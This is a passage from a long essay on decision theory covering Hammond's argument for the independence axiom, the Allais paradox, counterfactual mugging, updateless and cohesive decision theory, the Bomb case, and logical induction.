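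The argument works for any three lotteries and any positive $\alpha$, so she satisfies independence. It fails if $\alpha$ can be zero, because both plans would then amount to $N$, both would be acceptable, and she would have to be indifferent between any $L$ and any $M$. Hammond therefore excludes branches with no chance of happening.

The last step assumes that she values a plan only by the probabilities it gives to outcomes. Hammond gets this from a principle he calls consequentialism, under which the shape of a tree doesn't matter if the same lotteries are available. As McClennen notes in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), this principle also requires her to do equally well whether she chooses step by step or picks a complete plan at the start. Hammond's other main premise is that she behaves in the rest of a tree as she would if it were the whole tree.

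If her behaviour meets these conditions in every finite tree, her preferences must also be complete and transitive. Adding continuity gives expected utility. Grilo (2026) explains in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* that completeness comes mostly from Hammond's assumption that she always finds at least one option acceptable. An agent who can't compare two options and picks arbitrarily then looks like one who finds them equally good. This explanation is right for a single pair, but the theorem also requires such apparent ties to be transitive. It therefore excludes the woman with two job offers, because her apparent ties are not transitive.

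### How the Allais pattern breaks a plan

We can turn the Allais choices into trees of this kind. The agent first learns whether her ticket is one of the first 11. If it is, she chooses between a certain million and a gamble with a 10 in 11 chance of five million. If it isn't, she gets whatever the other tickets pay.

| Prize on tickets 12–100 | Her plan | If she would take the million at the node | If she would take the gamble at the node |
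|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Gamble ($D$ over $C$) | Abandons her plan | Keeps her plan |
| One million | Take the million ($A$ over $B$) | Keeps her plan | Abandons her plan |

Separability requires her to make the same choice at the node in both trees, because the same things can still happen. So she must abandon her plan in one of them. Let's suppose she would take the certain million.

A dealer can profit from this if the agent doesn't look ahead. Suppose she starts with $C$, which pays the million if her ticket is one of the first 11. Before the draw, she pays a euro to exchange it for $D$. If her ticket is one of the first 11, she pays another euro to switch back to $C$. She ends up with what $C$ would have given her, minus one or two euros.

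The 2026 essay *On The Independence Axiom* describes a similar series of trades. It first claimed that a sophisticated chooser, who predicts her later choices, is safe from money pumps, but Thornley objected and the author added a correction. Suppose she has $D$ and knows she can later switch to the million for free at the node. She expects to switch, which would leave her with $C$, so she might pay 1,000 euros now to remove that option. She could have kept $D$ without paying by not switching at the node.

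She may even refuse free information. If she has to choose between the million and the gamble before learning anything about her ticket, she gets $D$. If she first learns whether her ticket is one of the first 11, she will take the million when it is, so she ends up with $C$, which she likes less. The essay's sequel, *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, credits the general result to Peter Wakker, who showed in 1988 that violating independence can make an agent who hasn't committed to a plan prefer not to know something.

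### Risks already borne

Savage had the common preferences himself, but came to think they were a mistake. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) quotes his explanation. A man buying a car for 2,134.56 dollars is tempted to add a radio for another 93.85, because the difference seems trifling. Then he realises that if he already had the car, he would not pay that much for a radio. If the Allais choices are like this, the other 89 tickets distort people's judgement about the first 11.

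In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) defends agents who let those tickets count. At the choice node, such an agent still compares the complete lotteries she compared at the start, including the risks she has already borne that came to nothing. If the other tickets would have paid nothing, she compares $C$ with $D$ and takes the gamble. If they would have paid a million, she compares $A$ with $B$ and takes the million. She keeps her plan in both trees. Machina objects that separability is the sequential version of what these agents already reject, so an argument that assumes it can't show they are wrong.

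Machina's agent differs from a resolute chooser, who carries out a plan that she would otherwise abandon. Machina's agent isn't tempted to abandon her plan, because the risk she bore still matters to her at the decision node. Gustafsson's complaint that resolute choosers act against their own preferences therefore doesn't apply to Machina's agent.

In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either directly. This preference violates independence, which implies that a coin toss between two equally good results is as good as each of them. She tosses the coin and Benjamin loses. He reminds her that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and demands another toss. She refuses because he has had his chance.

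If she obeyed separability, she would have to agree to toss again, because the first toss is over and she faces the same choice as before, between giving Abigail the treat and tossing a coin. She would have the same reason after every toss, so neither child would ever get the treat.

The first toss understandably matters to her, since it gave Benjamin a fair chance. It is harder to see why the other 89 tickets should matter to someone who has drawn ticket 5 and only wants money. Machina shows that such a person can have preferences that depend on those tickets and still keep their plans, but this doesn't give them a reason to have those preferences.

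### A couple with a chance of California

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI safety, rejects independence because of a similar concern for fairness. In his example, Alice wants to live in Atlanta and her husband Bob wants to live in Boston. Bob has an 80 per cent chance of getting a job in California. He would love living there, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. They will move to California if he gets the job, but they have to decide where to go if he doesn't.

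Garrabrant proposes ranking lotteries by the geometric average of the two people's expected utilities. If both count equally, this gives the same ranking as multiplying the two numbers. Suppose their utilities are as follows:

| City | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 |
| Boston | 1 | 5 |
| California | 1 | 10 |

Without the possibility of California, Boston scores $1\times5=5$ and Atlanta scores $4\times1=4$, so they would choose Boston over Atlanta. They would like a coin toss between the two even more. It gives Alice an expected utility of 2.5 and Bob 3, for a score of 7.5. With an 80 per cent chance of California, their two plans score:

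$$\text{Boston otherwise: }\;1\times(0.8\times10+0.2\times5)=9,$$

$$\text{Atlanta otherwise: }\;(0.8\times1+0.2\times4)\times(0.8\times10+0.2\times1)=13.12.$$

Bob's prospects are already so good that Alice should have her way if he doesn't get the job, so they plan to go to Atlanta in that case. If the job falls through and someone offers to let them switch from Atlanta to Boston for a penny, they refuse. They would have accepted if California had never been possible.

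This only works if Bob, in Atlanta without the job, still counts his lost chance as a benefit. Garrabrant thinks the usual theory rules this out from the start. In a comment that *On The Independence Axiom* quotes, he says every argument he knows for utility assumes that people who observe something stop caring about the possible worlds where they would have observed something else.

### Describing outcomes more finely

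Defenders of expected utility usually reply that these examples describe the outcomes too coarsely. Winning nothing after passing up a certain million may bring a disappointment that winning nothing against long odds doesn't. Thornley said in response to the essay that, if so, the two are different outcomes and the Allais choices don't violate independence. Similarly, a treat that Abigail wins in a fair toss differs from one that her mother hands her. Hammond (1992) argues in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* that a broader notion of a consequence answers many familiar criticisms of the theory.

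The couple is a harder case because the outcome would have to record both that Bob didn't get the job and how likely he was to get it. Their plan depends on that probability. If the chance had been only 1 per cent, Boston would have scored about 5.05 and Atlanta 4.33, so they would have planned on Boston.

If we can include anything we like in the description of an outcome, nobody can violate independence. The same loophole let us give the twitching robot a utility function. *On The Independence Axiom* therefore distinguishes this empty version of the axiom from one in which outcomes are sums of money or numbers of lives. People often violate the second version.

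But some finer descriptions can be tested. One reader of the essay suggested offering people the Allais choices with the money going to a good cause, without ever telling them the result. They couldn't be disappointed, so anyone who still chose $A$ and $D$ would be violating independence. Thornley liked the idea and knew of no such study. The mother's concern for fairness can also be tested, like the debtor's aversion to fraud. If she cares about fairness, she should agree to another toss if she discovers that the coin had two heads, and she should toss a coin for the next treat too.

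Finer outcomes also cause a problem for Hammond's proof. The proof requires every finite tree that can be built from the available outcomes to be possible, so any outcome must be able to appear at the end of any branch. But "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" can't appear in a tree without a toss, and nobody can be disappointed about passing up a certain million that was never on offer. Adding more history to an outcome reduces the number of trees it fits. We could still ask the mother what she would choose in the impossible trees, but we could never observe those choices.

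### What the theorem supports

*On The Independence Axiom* compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before finding that consistent geometries could do without it. Its main claim is that independence is sufficient for avoiding a sure loss but not necessary. By Hammond's theorem, an agent who violates independence can't have both dynamic consistency and separability. This supports the claim that independence isn't necessary, because she can keep dynamic consistency and give up separability.

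A short argument, though not the theorem itself, shows that she is then safe. Suppose she knows the whole tree, never picks a plan if another would do better whatever happens, and carries out the plan she picks. If she could plan to refuse every offer, she can't end up worse off in every case than if she had refused, because she would have rejected any plan that led to that. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* gives a result of this kind for finite trees. She does need to know about the offers in advance.

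Independence is sufficient to protect an agent only in combination with the other axioms, and only if she doesn't change what she wants or update her beliefs badly. The woman who discounts rewards by their delay, for example, could satisfy independence every day and still lose money to a dealer.

The essay's other claims need more support. It argues that the Allais choices are rational because the rest of a gamble can act as a safety net, so people can take more risk when the other tickets pay well. One critic pointed out that people instead play safe when the other 89 tickets pay a million and take the risk when those tickets pay nothing. The essay also presents the many theories that relax independence as encouraging. Thornley replied that some of these, including prospect theory, were meant to describe how people choose, not how they should, though he noted that the philosopher Lara Buchak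 defends one of the theories as a standard of rationality.

The essay's main example of a rational agent who violates independence comes from ergodicity economics, an approach developed by the physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators. On this approach, a gambler should maximise the long-run growth rate of her wealth. Suppose each round of a game multiplies her wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Her expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, but one win and one loss together multiply her wealth by 0.9. If she keeps playing, she will almost certainly lose nearly everything.

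Critics replied that in games like this, maximising growth means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, which satisfies independence. The essay's author answered that the formula depends on the game. When wins and losses are fixed sums instead of percentages, the gambler should maximise expected wealth. But the author accepts in the sequel that within any one fixed environment, the rule coincides with expected utility. Another critic said that sticking to a plan isn't evidence of violating independence, since expected utility maximisers stick to their plans too. To show a violation, the essay would need a case in which the gambler keeps to her plan even though she would choose something else if she assessed her remaining options afresh.

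The same critic argued that anyone who gives up separability sometimes takes an option that satisfies her own preferences less than another she could have had. This is a fair objection to a resolute chooser whose later preferences concern only what can still happen. It doesn't work against Machina's mother, because her preferences also concern the toss that Benjamin lost, and tossing again would satisfy them less.

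## Choosing one policy for every branch

Machina's mother refuses a second toss because she cares about fairness. Someone who cares only about money can also have a reason to consider a branch that didn't happen, if her winnings in one branch depend on what she would do in another. The girl who tossed a coin with her brother over the washing-up was in a similar position, because how she responded to losing affected whether he would toss with her.

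### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) presents this kind of dependence as a puzzle. In the version that Demski and colleagues use, an honest being called Omega, who predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the player for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, Omega gives her 100 dollars if he predicts that she would have paid after heads, and nothing otherwise. In Nesov's original, the player hears about the game only after she has lost the toss, and she will never meet Omega again.

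| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected gain before the toss | Gain once she knows it is heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −10 | +100 | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = 45 | −10 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the player had known about the game in advance, she could have signed a contract that would cost her more than 10 dollars if she refused to pay. A resolute chooser could have planned to pay, without needing a contract. But the player had no chance to do either. To pay now, she would have to carry out a plan she never made, on the grounds that she would have made it if she had known about the game.

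Hammond's argument for independence assumes that the lottery on the other branch stays the same whatever the agent chooses, so it doesn't cover this game, where her choice after heads determines her prize after tails. Each policy still amounts to a lottery, and an agent who prefers the first lottery to the second can satisfy independence. But she must give up separability, because after heads the only thing that can still happen to her is losing 10 dollars.

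Both standard decision theories recommend refusing. Causal decision theory does so because paying causes only a loss. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by the results the agent should expect if she performs them, given everything she knows. She knows the coin landed heads, so she expects to lose 10 dollars if she pays.

These agents might still want to commit beforehand to paying. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, supposes that Omega makes his prediction by scanning the player and simulating her. A causal decision theorist would commit before the scan, because her commitment would affect the simulation. After the scan she would refuse to commit, even if she hadn't yet heard how the coin landed. An evidential decision theorist would commit at any time until she heard the result, as long as she thought her decision was good evidence of what the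 simulation did.

### Two versions of updateless decision theory

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a rule that leads the player to pay without any commitment. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), he pictures the agent as a program that receives all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. Anything else that runs the same program on the same input, including a predictor's simulation, gets the same output. The agent should therefore choose an output by considering its consequences everywhere, not only where the agent seems to be.

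The rule became known as updateless decision theory, or UDT, and its original version as UDT 1.0. Let $o$ be an observation, $A_o$ the actions available after it, $u$ the agent's utility and $\pi^*$ its actual policy. The agent's prior $p$ gives its beliefs before any observations. In the notation of Demski and colleagues, the rule is

$$\pi^*(o)=\arg\max_{a\in A_o}\;\mathbb E_p\big(u\mid \pi^*(o)=a\big),$$

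where "arg max" picks out the action with the highest expected utility. An evidential decision theorist would calculate this expectation given $o$ as well as the action. UDT 1.0 leaves $o$ out, so after heads the player still averages over both sides of the coin. Paying is worth 45 and refusing 0, so she pays.

Omega doesn't have to predict perfectly for paying to be the better policy. If he predicts correctly with probability $q$, paying is worth $-5+50q$ and refusing is worth $50-50q$, so paying is better whenever $q$ is above 0.55.

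Despite the name, an updateless agent can respond to what it sees, because its policy can prescribe different actions after different observations. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws the balls one at a time without replacing them, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball is red. Its score for each draw is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. If the first ball is red, the best policy is to say 4/9 for the next draw, which is also the probability given by Bayes' rule. Each prediction affects only its own score, so the agent can find the best prediction for every possible history separately. For the same reason, an updateless commuter still checks the weather and takes the bus if it is raining.

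UDT 1.0 can go wrong when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues imagine offering an agent a red button and a green one. After it presses one, they erase its memory of the press, tell it that this is its second turn, and ask it to choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows these rules throughout.

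Suppose that on each turn the agent thinks the other press is green with probability $g$, whatever it does now. Pressing green is then worth $10g$ and pressing red $5(1-g)$, so red is better if $g$ is below 1/3. An agent that expects itself to press red will do so both times and get 5 dollars. Neither press is a mistake given the other, although the agent could have got 10 dollars by pressing green both times. The problem arises only because the agent can tell the two turns apart. If they looked identical, it would have to choose one response for both, and it would choose green.

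Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would produce the best policy overall. In 2010 he corrected the theory so that the agent chooses the whole policy at once. If $\Pi$ is the set of all policies, the corrected rule, UDT 1.1, is

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\mathbb E_p\big(u\mid \pi^*=\pi\big).$$

With two buttons and two turns, there are four policies. Pressing green twice earns 10 dollars, pressing red twice earns 5, and the other two policies earn nothing, so the agent presses green twice.

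The encyclopedia entry gives a version of the problem in which the two choices are in different branches. We toss a coin, show the agent the result, and let it choose between 10 dollars and 20. We also simulate what it would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and give it nothing if the two choices differ. Under UDT 1.0, the agent may choose 10 dollars because it expects its counterpart to do the same, while under UDT 1.1 it always chooses 20. An agent with two turns at the buttons could have solved its problem by leaving itself a note, but here an agent that sees heads can't leave a note for its counterpart that sees tails.

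*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes UDT 1.1 as a calculation that doesn't depend on any input. The algorithm finds the best mapping from inputs to outputs, then looks up the output for whatever input it receives. If it stores the mapping, it never has to calculate an expected utility again. When several mappings are equally good, it may have to store the one it chose, or at least break ties in a fixed way. Suppose the prize were for pressing two different colours. Red then green would be exactly as good as green then red, but an agent that followed one mapping on its first turn and the other on its second would press the same colour twice and win nothing.

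### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham arrived at a similar theory independently, from the problem of Eve and the apple. His rule, on which Eve does whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do, is called cohesive decision theory. It ranks complete strategies by

$$\mathrm{CoEU}(CS)=\sum_i ic(w_i:CS)\,iu(w_i),$$

where $w_i$ is a possible world, $iu$ gives the agent's initial utilities, and $ic(w_i:CS)$ is her initial credence in that world if she follows strategy $CS$. The rule has a causal and an evidential form, depending on how we interpret that "if". Dai's theory adds the idea that the agent is a computation that may run in several places.

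Meacham also offers a variant that uses the agent's present utilities and her present estimate of her initial credences. Under the original formula, the Russian nobleman should still give away his land at 60, because his initial utilities were those of a socialist. Under the variant, he should follow the values he has at 60, so his younger and older selves disagree again. A shared prior therefore isn't enough to make agent-moments work together if their goals differ.

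Eve has no best strategy, so Meacham allows her any strategy that comes close enough to the upper limit of 1. Stopping after 100 pieces qualifies, but so does stopping after 101 or a million. The theory therefore permits her to stop but doesn't require it. If she switches to a longer strategy each time Satan makes an offer, she will still take every piece. McClennen's resolute chooser avoids this by settling on one strategy and keeping to it.

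People often ask Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial credences when she now has better ones. He answers that if "reasonable" just means maximising expected utility by present credences, the questioner is already assuming the standard theory. If the question is why anyone should accept the cohesive theory, he answers that it gives intuitively correct verdicts. This is a fair reply, but it makes the theory only as secure as its verdicts, and Meacham acknowledges that some of the theory's verdicts are odd.

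In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in the first of two boxes if and only if she predicts that a person will take only that box. The second box always contains a thousand dollars. In the usual version, the person can't see into the first box. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that Meacham's cohesive decision theory agrees with evidential decision theory in this version that the person should take only the first box. If both boxes are transparent, an evidential decision theorist takes both, but the evidential form of Meacham's theory still recommends taking only the first, even if the person can see the thousand dollars in the second.

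The other odd verdict concerns an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going. This seems a more serious fault, because the case doesn't involve predictors. The theory ranks strategies by how well they would turn out if she followed them, and ignores the chance that she won't.

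### A single decision with nothing to contradict

In a comment on an earlier post by Dai, Nesov had already described choosing whole strategies as making "only one global decision". He later argued that this undermines the usual case for expected utility. Decisions can cohere or conflict only if there is more than one. The coffee drinker can be money-pumped because her choice between $A$ and $B$ doesn't fit with her choices between the other cups. An agent that follows UDT 1.1 makes one choice from all policies, so it has no second choice to conflict with the first. Demski and colleagues likewise note that UDT 1.1 doesn't really involve "two distinct decision points".

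The agent never has to choose after somebody has removed most of the policies from its list, though we could ask what it would have chosen then. Any restriction it might discover later is already among the observations its policy covers.

The agent's separate acts may also look contrary to its goal. The player who wants money hands over 10 dollars and gets nothing back. In an example from the encyclopedia entry, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. If he steals something small anyway, carrying out the threat only leaves her worse off, so under standard game theory it is irrational to follow through. Under UDT, she should follow through if few people steal from someone who keeps such threats, because she would then rarely have to carry them out.

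An agent that makes only one choice needs a best policy, but it doesn't need to rank policies by their average result. Suppose a cautious player ranks them by their worst result in any branch. She refuses to pay Omega, because paying could leave her 10 dollars poorer and refusing never loses her anything. She is just as updateless as the player who pays, and her single choice doesn't contradict anything. The two formulas for UDT lead to paying partly because they assume expected utility.

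Dai's original proposal left room for other preferences. It allows a utility function $U(E_1,E_2,\dots)$ over a complete list of what happens in each possible world. This reduces to a weighted sum,

$$U(E_1,E_2,\dots)=\sum_i p_i\,u_i(E_i),$$

only if what the agent wants in one world doesn't depend on what happens in the others. He did use expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics, but called it a "temporary placeholder".

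Garrabrant went further and concluded that the concept of maximising expected utility is a mistake. Nesov disagrees. He thinks coherence between decisions is an important principle, even if nobody has stated it properly, and that a theory that leaves it out is incomplete. In his view, standard expected utility theory wrongly makes agents stop caring about other branches, while updateless theories can't explain what makes an agent's acts fit together.

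*On The Independence Axiom* discusses Benja Fallenstein's argument that choosing a complete plan supports independence instead. The argument relies on the principle that if one result of an experiment would make a plan seem more attractive to you, and the other would make it seem no less attractive, you should already find the plan more attractive. The essay accepts this for a being that surveys every possible history at once. However, the principle compares how a plan seems now with how it would seem after each result, and an agent that never reassesses its plan doesn't need a view about how it would seem later. The principle is plausible, but it seems to bring back the evaluations within branches that Nesov's agent can do without.

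### Not knowing which copy one is

Dai's doubts about independence started with a different kind of uncertainty, that of someone who may know everything about the world except where in it she is. He gives an example in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009). Suppose someone copies a woman while she sleeps, and she and the copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button $A$ gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button $B$ gives vaccine B. Button $C$ gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. The aim is for at least one of them to receive a vaccine that works.

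Suppose exactly one of the two vaccines works, and each is equally likely to be the one. The two women are in identical situations, so they press the same button. If they both press $A$ or both press $B$, they have an even chance of success, but if they both press $C$, they are certain to succeed. To each woman, pressing $C$ looks like a coin toss between vaccine A and vaccine B. Under independence, a coin toss between two equally good options can't be better than either of them, yet $C$ is better.

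This resembles the mother who preferred tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child, and we can reply in the same way, by describing the outcomes as "both get A", "both get B" and "one gets each". Pressing $C$ then leads with certainty to the third outcome, not to a mixture of the other two. Dai considers this reply but points out that, because the outcome is now the same whichever woman she is, the probability that she is the original no longer affects the decision.

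So the example doesn't refute independence for complete descriptions of the world, but it does show that an agent can't always work out what is best for her in each place she might be and then average the results. Nesov replied that the same is true of any kind of uncertainty, because a mind that can predict what happens in other possible worlds can make one world's results depend on another's, as Omega does in the mugging.

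### Refusing to pay

The obvious objection to paying Omega is that the coin has already landed, so nothing the player does now will get her 100 dollars. Defenders of paying answer that before the toss she would have wanted to be the kind of person who pays, and that being that kind of person means paying when Omega asks. Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice also applies here, since the player can regret that she isn't that kind of person without thinking that she should hand over 10 dollars now.

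One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* compared its problem to a more familiar one. A company has two lottery tickets left at 100 dollars each, and one of them must win 10,000 dollars. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. If you think you owe Bob 100 dollars, perhaps you should pay Omega too. Other readers pointed out that repaying Bob preserves a friendship and encourages him to do such favours again. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept the winnings if he had expected you not to repay him. These differences seem enough to explain why people would pay Bob but refuse Omega.

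A better argument for paying comes from a symmetrical version of the game. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for 10 dollars, then gives the player 100 if she would also have paid had it landed the other way. A player who always pays is certain to gain 90 dollars, while one who always refuses gains nothing. Yet once the coin has landed, a player who treats her behaviour in the other branch as fixed has a reason to refuse, because her prize doesn't depend on whether she pays in this one. Like Eve's choices about the pieces of apple, her two refusals each make sense given the other, but together they leave her worse off than always paying would, whichever way the coin lands.

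This doesn't quite show that she should pay in the original game. An evidential decision theorist who is sure she would act the same way after heads and tails will pay in the symmetrical game too, because paying is evidence that she would have paid in the other branch. In the original game, she already knows she is in the branch without a prize, so this evidence gives her no reason to pay.

The verdict also depends on which beliefs count as the prior. Another reader invented No-mega, who gives money to people who would have refused Omega. Let the reward be 100 dollars, and let $p$ be the probability of meeting No-mega rather than Omega. A policy of paying Omega is worth $45(1-p)$ and a policy of refusing is worth $100p$, so paying is better only if $p$ is below 9/29, or about 0.31. If the player's prior dates from before she knew which one she would meet, she has to consider both. If it dates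 from after Omega appeared but before she knew the result of the toss, she can ignore No-mega and pay. If it already includes the result, she refuses.

Meacham faces the same choice when he says what "initial credences" are. He prefers the credences the agent ought to have with no evidence, because he finds it arbitrary to use the first ones she ever had. He also mentions the credences that an ideal person in her situation would start with. It is hard to see why facts about a prior that nobody may ever have held should decide whether she gives up her money today. Ordinary Bayesians need a prior too, as a defender can point out, but they don't have to keep acting on it after the evidence comes in.

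### The Bomb case

Functional decision theory, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a close relative of UDT that evaluates the output of the agent's decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. *A critique of functional decision theory* (MacAskill, 2019) presents a case with higher stakes, in which an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death. Right is empty and costs 100 dollars to take. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor's error rate was one in a trillion trillion.

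If the agent's policy is to take Left even when she sees the bomb, the predictor almost certainly foresees this and leaves no bomb, and she saves 100 dollars. The policy therefore has the higher expected value unless her death is as bad as losing $100\times10^{24}=10^{26}$ dollars. Functional decision theory recommends taking Left. But once she sees the bomb, she knows what each choice will do to her. MacAskill holds that an agent with no uncertainty should take the option with the best result, a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs.

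One defender replied that she is like a gambler who loses a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one and then complains that it was irrational. The comparison supports making the bet, but the gambler complains after he has lost, whereas she can still take Right. Wolfgang Schwarz makes a related objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*, using the transparent boxes. Most people who take only the first box leave with a million dollars, but he thinks the rational choice is to take both, because that guarantees a thousand dollars more. The dispute is about whether to judge a choice by the options the agent has or by how well people who choose that way tend to do.

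Another reply is that UDT's answer depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb, so UDT gives the same answer as MacAskill. The case is an objection to UDT only if the simulation also saw a bomb. But then the agent can't be sure that she isn't the simulation, and if she is, taking Left wouldn't burn anyone and would help the real person.

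Dai thinks the objection still has some force for human beings. A person who may be a simulation could reason that her choice matters to her only if she is real, and that if she is real she should avoid the bomb. She cares about what happens to *her*, not to everyone who runs the same decision procedure. UDT can't represent such values, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking any place in them as the agent's own. Dai isn't sure that these values are justified, but he thinks people seem to have them.

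The same applies to the mugging. Demski and colleagues compare UDT to a utilitarian who maximises the total welfare of her possible selves. The player in the heads branch gives up 10 dollars so that her counterpart in the tails branch can have 100. If she cares only about money in her own branch, she and her counterpart have different goals, and asking her to pay is like asking one person to make a sacrifice for another. Wanting money is then not enough to make her pay. She would also have to care about the other branch or have an agreement with her counterpart, who has nothing to offer in return.

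### The acts and their common source

An observer who saw only the heads branch, where the player pays, would find it hard to believe that she wants money. Someone who knew her whole policy could see that it earns more on average than refusing. Taken together as a policy, her choices are therefore coherent with respect to a goal we specified in advance, even though paying works against that goal on its own.

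We can include too much if we go further and say that any acts with a common source belong to one agent. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) explains Dai's idea by telling a reader who doesn't know which copy she is, "You're all your copies at once". But Meacham describes an extension of his theory in which a single global strategy assigns a part to every possible agent. If following the same strategy were enough, all of them would be one agent. Nesov accepts that we can describe several cooperating agents as one or one agent as several, and calls merging "just a way of looking at the system".

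Choices can also come from a common source that has no goal. For example, somebody could fill in a complete policy by rolling dice and then follow it. Even a common source with a goal may not be enough. In the two-button example, both of the agent's presses come from the same rule, prior and utility function, but under UDT 1.0 it can still press red twice. The presses reliably serve its goal only when it chooses them together.

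The commuter, by contrast, can decide each morning separately and still follow the best of her four plans, because what she does on a wet morning has no effect on a dry one. Choosing actions for all the branches together makes a difference only when the branches affect each other or when she cares about how they combine.

We can test for joint choice by changing something in one branch and watching what the agent does in another. Suppose Omega lowers the prize for tails from 100 dollars to 5. The policy of paying is now worth $0.5\times(-10)+0.5\times5=-2.50$ dollars. A player who pays to make money will start refusing after heads, although nothing in that branch has changed. A player who pays because she likes giving money to strangers will keep paying.

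## Logical time: agreement between earlier and later stages of reasoning

Theories like UDT 1.1 assume that the player who meets Omega knows everything that follows from her beliefs, so she can compare all her policies at once. Real agents don't know all these consequences, so further reasoning can change their minds. The diner who agreed to split the bill changed hers once she had added up her own dishes, and it isn't obvious whether she should follow her earlier or her later judgement.

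### Not knowing what follows from what one knows

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, imagine a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows which program it runs can still be unsure about the output for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss she didn't see, or the program may calculate whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which she hasn't had time to work out. She can work out the answer about the digit by thinking, but not how the coin landed. Her uncertainty about the digit is called logical uncertainty.

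Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about the digit. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, because the first claim can't be true while the second is false. A claim is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must already be certain that the digit is a 7.

Dutch book arguments are just as demanding. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can take money from anyone who hasn't, by offering her bets at odds she considers fair. Demski and colleagues note that such arguments assume the bookmaker knows exactly as much as his customer. It is hard to say what that means here, because both may know the definition of π, and the bookmaker has only drawn more conclusions from it.

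### A market in mathematical claims

Logical induction replaces this demand with a weaker one, that nobody can take unlimited money from the agent by a method that is easy to compute. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the agent's confidence in a claim $\varphi$ on day $n$ as the price, $P_n(\varphi)$, at which the agent will buy or sell a share that pays a dollar if $\varphi$ is true. Every day, a slow process, such as a community of mathematicians who check proofs, publishes more theorems. Traders look at the history of prices and place orders. A trader is efficiently computable if the time he needs to compute his orders for day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

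On any day, the theorems published so far leave many questions open, so a trader's holdings have a range of possible values. He exploits the agent if his possible losses stay bounded while his possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day $t$. Until then he can lose at most $t/2$ dollars. Afterwards every share is worth a dollar, so by day $n$ he is $n/2$ dollars ahead. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit.

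Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can produce such prices no matter when each theorem is proved. For any single trader, there are prices at which he would not trade. The program combines the traders into one, adding more each day, and finds prices at which this combined trader would not trade.

This works only if traders respond gradually to prices. The sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents" shows why. It is true and worth buying if its price is below 50 cents, and false and worth selling otherwise. A trader who switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would want to trade at every price. If he changes his orders gradually as the price rises, there must be a price at which he neither buys nor sells.

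A logical inductor often reaches the right answer well before a proof is available. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove that it always will, and it takes longer and longer to run. For large enough $n$, the inductor is nearly certain by day $n$ that the $n$th output is 0, 1 or 2, even if the program wouldn't finish running until long afterwards. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying these claims cheaply and waiting for the results. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. The inductor also learns to trust its future prices more than its present ones.

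All these guarantees concern the long run. A finite number of absurd prices costs the agent only a finite amount, so her early beliefs can be almost anything. The method is also far too slow to use, and it doesn't help her decide which questions to think about. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, calls it a "partial solution". It also only partly secures the unity of an agent, because it limits how her confidence may develop but still allows an early stage and a late one to disagree sharply about any particular claim.

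### Ordering events by what depends on them

Demski's idea of logical time helps to describe such stages. In logical time, a calculation comes before whatever depends on its result, even if someone does the calculation later by the clock. The imagined chess game comes before the real move in this sense.

The difference between the two orders matters in Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after Derek Parfit. A traveller without cash is stranded in the desert. A driver will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him once they arrive, but by then she will have nothing to gain from paying. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who studies facial expressions, so she can't bluff.

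His prediction comes before her decision in clock time. But he makes it from experience, and it is accurate because her reasoning resembles that of other people whose faces he has read. His prediction and her decision both depend on how facial expressions relate to behaviour, a fact that Demski places much earlier in logical time.

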